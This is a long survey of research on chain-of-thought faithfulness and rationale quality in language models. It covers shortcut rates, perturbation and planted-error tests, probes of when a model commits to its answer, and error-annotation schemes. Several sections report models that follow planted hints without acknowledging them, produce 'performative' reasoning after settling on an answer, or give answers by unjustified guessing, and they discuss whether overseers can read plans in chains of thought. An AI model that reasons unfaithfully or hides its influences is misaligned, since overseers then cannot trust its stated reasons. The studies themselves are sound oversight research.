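To detect shortcuts on a large scale, Ren and colleagues used three model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and took a majority vote. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. When one of the three had written the solution, only the other two judged it, and they had to agree. Ren and colleagues also had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, and used some of these to refine the judges' instructions.

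| Problems | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Textbook problems and easy mathematics | 2.2% |
| Competition problems, including Olympiad level | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions | 37.4% |

These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones, even though the definition requires a correct answer. They also include weaker models. With only the strongest version from each model family, the last two figures fall to 16.1% and 26.3%.

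On the competition and HLE problems together, the share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics set, and 42% on the mathematics in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because integers are easier to guess and check than formulas.

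The judges agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. They missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, which seems too strong. With those error rates, the judges would overstate the share of solutions with shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%, because they would wrongly flag more clean solutions than they missed shortcuts. But the error rates evidently vary, since the judges flagged only 2.2% of solutions to the easier problems. A separate correction, based on the experts' labels and an earlier judge, raised the estimates. The one for mathematics, for example, rose from 31% to about 37%. The large difference between easy and hard problems is convincing, but a figure such as Gemini's 8.2% could be too high or too low.

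Ren and colleagues also told models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy on 1,008 hard attempts fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and models gave up on 22.5% of the attempts. The share of attempts that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models could have derived the answers they had been guessing, this share should have risen. It did rise for competition mathematics under a milder prompt, from 51.9% to 56.2%, so models seem to have taken some shortcuts there on problems they could have solved without them. The strict prompt also made models give up on some physics problems that they could solve properly.

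### Whether a search can justify an answer

Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaces the number theory the problem was meant to test and verifies only that the candidate primes give the right product.

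The first reason is fair, but the second is not. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so once the model has found six primes with the right product, no other answer is possible. If the primality tests and the multiplication are correct, the solution fully justifies its answer, even though it does not derive it in the intended way.

A search or a guess justifies an answer if a conclusive check confirms the candidate and something rules out the alternatives. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, trying whole numbers soon turns up 2 and 3, and these are the only roots because a quadratic equation has at most two. A solution that stopped at 2 would have found a root without ruling out others.

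Many of the other shortcuts fail this test. One model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fits, and stopped without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Another was asked to find the longest tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. It described a formula as known and applied it after checking it for 4, 6 and 8 points, which is not enough to establish a general formula.

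The judges' classification suggests that guesses like these are the larger problem. In mathematics, 44.0% of the shortcuts were guessed formulas and 24.7% were guessed answers, while numerical search and enumeration together made up about 16%. These shares are rough because the judges were poor at telling the kinds of shortcut apart. The share of unjustified answers is probably somewhat lower than the shortcut rate, which measures how often models avoided the intended reasoning.

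The prime search deserves less credit than a derivation in a test of mathematical ability, but it works just as well for someone who only needs the primes.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A formal proof is the most conclusive check on a rationale. In a system such as Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The proof can use a theorem from a library only if the library contains a checked proof of it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean to check proofs.

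Such a check shows that the result is justified, whether the model found the proof by insight, by trying thousands of variations or by adapting something from its training data. The shortcuts in Ren and colleagues' study would no longer be a problem for correctness if a complete proof followed them. But the check covers only the finished proof. The chain of thought before it may contain false claims and abandoned attempts, and may reflect little of how the model found the proof.

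In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use the proof assistant Lean when they reason. He also said OpenAI had released the chain of thought, but according to the magazine, the company released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with another OpenAI model.

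A Lean version of this proof would establish beyond reasonable doubt that the conjecture is false, but not how the model found the disproof. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of Puduppully's co-authors, suspects that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the written steps mainly make a good continuation more likely. A correct proof is compatible with both his account and Bubeck's. Readers cannot use a rewritten summary to decide between them either, because its editors may have removed the detours and errors that would help show how the model worked.

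## Whether the answer depends on the rationale

A machine-checked proof can justify a result without showing how the model reached it. Philosophers make a similar distinction about people, who can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it.

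One of its examples is a superstitious lawyer whose client appears to have committed seven murders. Everyone else believes that the client also committed an eighth, but the lawyer trusts a card reading that says he did not. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of the eighth murder. The lawyer accepts the argument, but wants so badly to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found that only faith in the cards keeps the lawyer convinced of the client's innocence. Philosophers disagree about whether this lawyer knows that the client is innocent of the eighth murder. But a judge who reads the argument has a good reason to acquit the client of it, whatever convinced the lawyer.

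A sound rationale can likewise justify an answer to the reader even if the model reached the answer another way. The usual test of whether the answer depends on the rationale is to change or remove the rationale and see whether the answer changes. This test resembles the dispositional account that Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*. On that account, people hold a belief for a reason if losing the reason would dispose them to revise the belief or give it up. The test doesn't require models to have beliefs.

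Two difficulties from the philosophical literature also apply to models. First, an effect can have more causes than it needs. A table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle stays up if someone removes the middle leg, even though that leg was carrying some of the weight. A model may likewise use its written working and still be able to get the answer without it. Second, a cause is not always a reason. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is so rattled by seeing Sylvia that he spills his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but is no reason for it. Similarly, when a model copies its answer from a leaky rationale, the text causes the answer without being a reason for it.

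Many researchers don't ask whether a model's answer depends on its rationale. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed four tests that later studies build on. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice datasets. The model wrote a chain of thought, usually three to six sentences long, and then gave its answer in response to a second prompt.

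Suppose a model is asked what 5! equals. It writes a chain of sentences stating that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that this product is 120, and that the answer is therefore 120. In the first test, the researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the model already answers 120 after the first sentence, the later sentences did not change its answer.

In the second test, another model rewrites one sentence to include a mistake, such as giving a product as 100, and the original model continues from there. An answer of 100 would show that the altered step affected the answer. In one real question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After a planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

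Each score below is roughly the share of answers that changed when Lanham and colleagues cut or altered the chain, averaged over all the places where they did so.

| Dataset | Score, cutting | Score, mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
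| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

How much the answer depended on the rationale varied greatly between datasets, and greater dependence did not always mean a greater gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain of thought often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so it must have replaced right answers with wrong ones nearly as often as the reverse.

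If the answer doesn't change after the rationale is cut short, the result is ambiguous because the model may be able to finish the working itself. When a mistake is planted, the model writes a new ending to the chain, so some answers may change by chance. This could partly explain why the scores for planted mistakes are higher on every dataset.

The third test checks whether a chain helps through some hidden code in its wording. Another model, which does not see the question, paraphrases the beginning of the chain, and the original model continues from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that any benefit from the chain did not come from its exact wording. But paraphrasing would also make no difference to a model that ignored its chain, so this test cannot show that the answer depends on the chain.

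The fourth test replaces the chain with a row of dots, which gives the model as much room to compute as a real chain but no content. The dots did not raise accuracy on any dataset, and on some they lowered it slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such input. This is good evidence that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit for this model, though a model trained to use dots might behave differently.

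Wei and colleagues had already tried something similar with the examples in their prompts. In one version, the examples showed only dots before the answer, one for each character in the problem's equation. In another, the reasoning came after the answer. On GSM8K, both versions did about as well as prompts with no reasoning, whereas putting the reasoning before the answer more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. More than half of those models' right answers must therefore have been to problems they got wrong when prompted without reasoning. This is strong evidence that answers depend on the reasoning across a dataset, but it does not identify which answers depended on it, or on which steps.

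### Planting an error and making the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed a larger version of the planted-mistake test. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered a single step, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the rationale, then deleted everything after it and made the model continue.

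In one of Jia and Mu's examples, a girl in the original step has 5 apples, buys 3 more and ends up with 8. In the altered step, she buys 7 more and ends up with 12. If the model continues with 12 and gets the answer wrong, the error has propagated. If it points out that the number in the question is 3, it has corrected itself. If it continues with 8 without comment, Jia and Mu call this a bypass.

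These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Dataset | Accuracy before any change | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Propagation rises as the model's accuracy falls, but the type of error also differed between datasets. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic sign. On the other two datasets, they changed the text, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. GSM8K might therefore have a low rate because the model recovers more easily from numerical errors, rather than because the problems are easier.

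To separate the two explanations, they also inserted textual errors into GSM8K solutions and numerical errors into multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Textual | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of both kinds propagated more often on the harder task, so the kind of error cannot explain the whole difference. In Jia and Mu's regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. These shares understate how much the kind of error matters. The propagation rates for the two kinds differ by 46 points on multistep arithmetic, where a wrong number does more damage because the task consists of calculating with it.

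The most convincing evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all had the same format and kinds of planted error. Propagation ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The exact rates are less certain, particularly for BIG-Bench Hard, where human annotators put propagation in a random sample at 24% rather than 44%.

Lucky guesses could also explain the trend. They make up a larger share of a model's right answers on hard questions, and almost any disturbance might turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer. Jia and Mu partly answer this objection by reporting that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted words than the bypasses did.

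### Whether recovery counts against dependence

Jia and Mu conclude that if the model still gets the right answer despite an error in its written chain, the chain did not determine the answer. This seems too quick, because the model may have corrected the error in the chain and then relied on the chain completely. For example, it might write "wait, the problem says 3" and continue from the corrected number. Similarly, if an accountant corrects a wrong figure in a ledger and then calculates the total, the total still depends on the ledger.

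A silent bypass is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the chain, checked the altered step against the question and used the right number without saying so, or recovered using earlier, undamaged steps. Errors a quarter of the way through the chain propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. This may be because a late error leaves more correct working for the model to draw on, but it also leaves fewer steps in which the error can spread.

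Propagation is therefore good evidence of dependence, but recovery is only weak evidence against it, because an ideal reasoner would depend on its working and still reject a step that contradicted the question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on reasoning, had propagation rates of only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the three datasets, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all of them. It might have relied less on its chain or checked it better. Cutting the chain short as well would help distinguish these explanations. If the model recovers from planted errors but fails without a chain, it is checking work that it needs. If it succeeds in both tests, the chain is probably unnecessary, as it must have been for the tiny models that solved short problems after traces from unrelated problems.

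### When the model settles on its answer

Several 2026 studies examine how early in a chain the final answer becomes predictable. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. They also interrupted the chain and forced the model to answer. Finally, they had another model read the partial chain and identify which answer, if any, the chain had indicated.

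On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The contrast between the two datasets was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Stopping the chain once a probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. This fits the planted-error tests, where written reasoning mattered most on questions the model found hard.

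In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made each model answer after every sentence of its chain of thought. They left out questions the model could answer correctly without a chain. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. On average, it came after 13% to 23% of the chain for Gemma 4, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

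They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence, but altering half the numbers there still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The design of the comparison also favours their conclusion. When they altered numbers before the boundary, they deleted the text after it, so the model could not use that text to recover, but when they altered numbers after the boundary, they left the text before it intact.

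A more basic problem is that checks that confirm an answer look useless in such a test. If a model gets 408 for 17 × 24 and checks it by another method, the answer stays the same. If the first result had been wrong, the check might have corrected it, and the boundary would have come later. The text after the boundary therefore consists largely of checks that found no error, and these tests cannot show that those checks were pointless.

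Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they estimated from the model's internal activity whether it had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially the same.

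These results show that a chain is a poor guide to when a model settles on its answer, but they are weaker evidence that the answer does not depend on the chain. In the cafeteria problem, once the model has written 23 − 20 = 3, it may settle on 9 internally before writing 3 + 6 = 9. It would then have the answer before the text states it, but the answer would still depend on the first step. Li and colleagues found that chains of thought tended to improve accuracy most where the timing matched least, though one planning dataset accounts for much of that correlation.

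### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ask whether this makes the answer depend more on the reasoning. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is based on cutting the chain short:

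CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives its answer after the first k tokens (words or parts of words) of the chain, and p_T is the probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. CIR is zero if the answer is equally likely wherever the chain stops.

Suppose, for example, that the probability is 0.25 for the first half of the chain and 1 for the second half. The divergence is 0.55 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the model had stopped writing as soon as it reached the answer, CIR would have been 0.55, so a long check at the end lowers the score even though the answer depends on the same steps.

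The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain gives a reader enough to predict the answer without the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and ask another model to predict it twice, once from the chain alone and once from the chain and the question. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. A chain that only copies the question could score 1, so they also use a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. SR is closer to measuring whether the chain supports the answer than whether the answer depends on the chain.

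Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, even though training generally improved accuracy. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. They then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended low, the model trained to reason did about 5 points worse on average than the one trained to answer directly. On puzzles where either measure had ended high, it did 18 points better. This is an unusually good check, because it shows that a low CIR identified tasks where the model did not need a chain.

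The problem also seems fixable, at least in small models. On eight puzzles with scores near zero, training first on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model raised CIR to about 0.4. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, with little or no loss of accuracy. A model could in principle earn that reward by becoming less likely to commit to an answer early, but Yu and colleagues report that the new chains contained more of the intermediate steps the puzzles require.

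### Influences that the rationale omits

A chain of thought can determine the answer and still leave out something that influenced both the chain and the answer. Lanham and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the prompts contained examples biased towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain offered other reasons and did not mention the examples.

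Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models each question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. According to Jia and Mu, models acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

Such omissions do not show that the answer was independent of the chain. The hint may have led the model to write a slanted argument, which then produced the answer. Results from Jia and colleagues suggest that acknowledging a hint and depending on the chain are separate properties. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the chain shifted the DeepSeek model's answers more. Jia and colleagues treat this as a defect in the blocking measure. It could also mean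 that the DeepSeek model relied more on its chain, even though the chain disclosed the hint less often.

The most recent results come from *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All thirty models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still follow hints to some extent, though less often when the hint is wrong. Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used such hints any more. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely said so.

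All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 points. The gap was still 19 points after excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. This may be because a right hint leads the model to look for an argument and find a good one. The chain would then give real reasons for the answer but omit the hint that prompted the search, as the lawyer's argument omits the cards.

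The figures for individual models are uncertain. For many recent models, developers release only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary may omit a mention of the hint. The results also depended considerably on which model was used as the judge, and the experiment did not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1.

A comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a LessWrong post about Chen and colleagues' paper, gives the main argument against taking these omissions as evidence that chains are uninformative. Following a hint requires almost no reasoning, so the model can do it internally while computing a single word, but a difficult plan with many dependent steps may be impossible without writing some of them down. This fits the results on hard questions, where cutting the chain or planting errors in it changes the answer most. An overseer may therefore be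 more likely to see a complicated plan than a simple bias in the text.

But a model that needs to write some of its reasoning may not write all of it. It could work through a plan openly and still omit the hint that made it favour that plan. Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight datasets, a chain changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Boppana and colleagues could likewise predict the largest DeepSeek model's answers earlier in the chain than those of smaller ones. A task that requires written reasoning from one model may not require it from its successor, so researchers have to repeat these tests for each new model.

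## The error categories annotators use

Annotators can find most faults in a rationale by reading it, but researchers have to run the model again to test whether the answer depends on the rationale. Annotators sort the faults they find into categories so that they can count them. A category is useful if it is clearly defined, different people apply it to the same cases, and it points to a cause or a remedy.

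"Arithmetic error" does well on every criterion. Anyone who works out 17 × 24 can see that 398 is wrong, a program can check the result, and a calculator would prevent the error. Nwadike and colleagues recommend using mechanical checks like this instead of judgments of plausibility wherever possible.

The category "commonsense mistake" is less informative, because it does not show whether the model lacked knowledge or read the question differently. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Jerry can carry 8 trays at a time and has to pick up 9 from one table and 7 from another. The model allowed two trips for the first table and one for the second, and answered 3. The dataset's answer is 2, because 16 trays make two full loads, and Kojima and colleagues called the model's answer a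 commonsense mistake. But a person who assumed that Jerry clears one table at a time would also answer 3.

### Rationales, steps and links

Annotators can label a whole rationale, a single step, or the link between a premise and a conclusion. The earlier rationale, that mushrooms stay fresh in a refrigerator because light spoils them and the inside is dark, would get a different label in each case. An annotator who labels whole rationales would call it incorrect. One who labels steps would mark only the claim about light as false. One who labels links would record a correct conclusion drawn from a false premise.

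The error rate also depends on whether annotators count steps or whole rationales. If each step of a ten-step rationale has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of rationales will contain an error.

### Labels for a whole rationale

Kojima and colleagues got OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to write chains of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, without any worked examples. They then read the chains for 50 CommonsenseQA questions the model answered correctly and 50 it got wrong.

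| Model's answer | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct chain | 78% |
| Right | Incorrect chain | 22% |
| Wrong | Commonsense mistake | 62% |
| Wrong | Logical mistake | 28% |
| Wrong | Factual mistake | 0% |
| Wrong | Other | 10% |

Kojima and colleagues describe commonsense mistakes as chains that are logically correct but lack common sense. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that toy cars are found in children's rooms and that children's rooms are in houses, so it chose "house" instead of the gold label, "child's room". Kojima and colleagues call this reasoning correct. If they also count it as a commonsense mistake, as seems likely, some errors in this category are disagreements with the dataset's label rather than faulty steps.

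One of the logical mistakes is a rationale that doesn't support the model's answer. Asked where to go for a grape, the model wrote that the first place to look is a fruit stand, which is the gold label. It then listed a grocery store, a vineyard and growing your own, and answered "food". The scheme has no separate category for rationales that point to a different option from the one the model chooses.

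For MultiArith, they divided logical mistakes into narrower categories, some of them from Wei and colleagues. They also compared prompts without worked examples (50 wrong answers) to prompts with them (42 wrong answers).

| Category, as a share of wrong answers | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical: calculator error | 8% | 26.2% |
| Logical: symbol mapping error | 4% | 2.4% |
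| Logical: one step missing | 6% | 7.1% |
| Logical: one unnecessary step | 10% | 2.4% |
| Logical: more complicated | 40% | 35.7% |
| Commonsense mistake | 10% | 23.8% |
| Factual mistake | 2% | 0% |
| Other | 20% | 2.4% |

With worked examples in the prompt, the model tended to make calculator errors when it put several operations on one line, as in 5 × 6 + 5 × 6 = 60 + 30 = 90, so making it write one operation per line might help. The largest category, "more complicated", doesn't point to a remedy because it is just the logical mistakes that fit no other category.

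### Labels for a step

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) drew up a longer list of nine error types after reading model-written rationales from five datasets.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or unconventional grammar |
| Factuality | Details of an object or named entity that do not match the problem |
| Hallucination | Information that is not in the problem and is irrelevant or wrong |
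| Redundancy | Information, possibly true, that the answer does not require |
| Repetition | A paraphrase of an earlier step |
| Missing step | Reasoning that lacks something needed to reach the correct answer |
| Coherency | Steps that contradict each other or do not hang together |
| Commonsense | Missing general knowledge, such as that all ducks are birds |
| Arithmetic | A mistake in calculation |

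"Factuality" in this list means agreement with the problem, so a step that copies a false statement from the problem has no factuality error. A "commonsense" error means that the rationale lacks general knowledge. Kojima and colleagues used the term for unwise choices between plausible options, so the two studies' counts of commonsense errors are not comparable.

The redundancy and repetition categories come close to measuring whether a rationale adds new information, but they may miss a vacuous one. For example, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" has no earlier step to repeat and contains nothing irrelevant to the answer.

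*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset of labelled rationales. Annotators first mark whether a step is relevant to the answer, then whether it introduces a fact, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both. They compare each fact with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and label it fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory or unsupported. They label each inference logically correct or incorrect.

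When annotators judge an inference, they assume the facts it relies on are true. One sample rationale puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong. Annotators are therefore applying the distinction between a valid rationale and a sound one to each step.

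The main part of the dataset has 1,002 rationales written by three models. Annotators found 98.6% of steps relevant and 87.5% of inferences correct, but only 43.8% of factual steps fully attributable. Of the rationales, 18.5% contained an incorrect inference and 77.3% contained a fact that was not fully attributable.

Annotators labelled 38.6% of the factual claims unsupported, but this does not show that most of the rationales contained falsehoods. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps, 21 were true. In most of those cases, the Wikipedia paragraphs were relevant but did not establish the claim without further knowledge. The label depends on the evidence someone found as well as on the step itself, so a better search could change the label even if the rationale stayed the same.

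### Labels for the link between premise and conclusion

In *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024) studied puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match items, such as shooting stars, with dates and places. They listed the errors in 30 rationales, then read 30 more at a time until they found no new kinds of error, stopping at 150. In their scheme, each sentence has at most one premise and one conclusion, and the sentence's label records whether each part is right.

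In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same scheme under different names. They altered well-known riddles so that the familiar answer no longer fits. The last column gives the range across five open models.

| Premise | Conclusion | Tyagi and colleagues | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Share of steps, altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | RR | Logically sound step | About 46–51% |
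| Right | Wrong | RW | Deductive failure | About 25–35%, together with compounded failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | WW | Compounded failure | Included above |
| Wrong | Right | WR | Fortuitous correctness | Under 6% |
| – | None drawn | NC | Declarative statement | About 17–19% |

Fortuitous correctness means that a single step reaches a right result through faulty reasoning, just as a whole rationale can be faulty and still end in the right answer. Few steps fall into this category, but lucky answers could still be common, because one such step at the end of a rationale is enough to produce one.

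Both schemes add more specific labels for the source of an error. Tyagi and colleagues label an error in a premise taken from the clues as a hallucination, an assumption or incomplete information. They label an error in a premise taken from earlier reasoning as a propagated error, a wrong assumption or incomplete information. They attribute a wrong conclusion to wrong reasoning, a propagated error or wrong elimination (failing to rule out every option that the clues exclude). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues merge the two kinds of incomplete information and rename the other labels.

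Both schemes record an unsupported step by labeling its premise "wrong", which is misleading because the premise can be true but too weak for the conclusion. The schemes differ on what makes a good step. Tyagi and colleagues require only that the premise and conclusion both be right, so a true but unrelated premise might pass. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also require that the conclusion follow from the premise.

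Tyagi and colleagues had GPT-4o apply their labels to rationales from five models. GPT-4o labeled most steps free of errors, yet the best model solved only 5.1% of the puzzles. One reason is that sentences without a conclusion count as free of errors, and they made up over 55% of Gemini-Pro's steps. Another is that correct inferences came mainly in the first half of a rationale and errors mainly in the second.

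### Broad criteria and long traces

Lee and Hockenmaier propose four criteria instead of a list of errors. The first three match the checks described at the start. Groundedness is whether a step is true to the question, validity is whether it follows, and coherence is whether earlier steps have prepared for it. The fourth, utility, is whether a step contributes to reaching the right answer, so redundant and irrelevant steps fail on it.

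Researchers measure utility in two ways. One is to compare a step with a known solution. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if a known solution continues with 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The other is to estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step. By the second measure, a sentence that leaks the right answer would have very high utility.

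A step can fail several criteria at once. Suppose the question states that Einstein died in 1955, and earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. A step that puts his death in 1965 is then ungrounded because it contradicts the question, and invalid because it contradicts the earlier steps. Annotators can also disagree about coherence. One team treated a statement that something contains one of its parts as a necessary step, and another did not.

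The names of the criteria are also used inconsistently. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates the four criteria from 1 to 5 but counts correct calculation under utility. Three of its scores were very highly correlated.

Labelling every step becomes impractical when a trace runs to thousands of words. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, had GPT-4 divide 1,236 traces from reasoning models into sections, each covering one subtask, with an average of 16 sections per trace. For each section, annotators recorded whether it:

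- shifts to a new strategy
- helps lead to the right answer
- contains an error and, if so, at which step the first one occurs
- reflects on earlier work and, if so, whether the reflection is correct

He and colleagues also sorted the errors into 23 types under eight headings: understanding, knowledge, logic, calculation, programming, form, completeness and special cases. In mathematics, the most common types were errors of reasoning (25.3%), understanding (15.7%) and calculation (15.4%).

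On average, 27% of the reasoning was not useful, which He and colleagues call redundant. But a section that tries a new approach and abandons it counts as not useful, even though it repeats nothing and may rule something out. They selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so the figure may differ for successful traces.

### One rationale under four schemes

Kojima and colleagues show a rationale that OPT-13B, a small model from 2022, wrote for an arithmetic problem. Megan baked 68 cupcakes, her brother ate 32, and she puts the rest in packages of 6. The right answer is (68 − 32) / 6 = 6 packages. The model divided 68 by 6 "to get 17", then divided 17 by 32 "to get 6", and concluded that Megan can make 6 packages. None of the studies labelled this rationale, so the labels below are inferred from their definitions.

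| Sentence | ROSCOE | REVEAL | Premise–conclusion scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan baked 68 cupcakes | No error | No error | No conclusion |
| 68 ÷ 6 = 17 | Arithmetic | Incorrect inference | Right premise, wrong conclusion |
| 17 ÷ 32 = 6 | Arithmetic | Undefined | Wrong premise, wrong conclusion |
| Megan can make 6 packages | No error | Undefined | Wrong premise, right conclusion |
| Whole rationale | Missing step | Incorrect | No label |

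Kojima and colleagues' scheme gives the whole rationale one label, which depends on whether the answer is right. They marked this answer wrong, so the rationale would count as a logical mistake. If they had marked it right, the label would be a right answer with an incorrect chain.

The schemes differ on how many errors there are and which one matters. Only the premise–conclusion scheme identifies the final 6 as luck. The missing subtraction, which only ROSCOE identifies, is the more basic fault, because even with correct arithmetic the plan gives 68 ÷ 6 ÷ 32, or about 0.35. A developer who saw only the "arithmetic" labels and gave the model a calculator would therefore make the answer worse. Annotators using the same scheme could also disagree. Someone who thinks 68 and 6 are not enough information for the first division would mark its premise wrong too.

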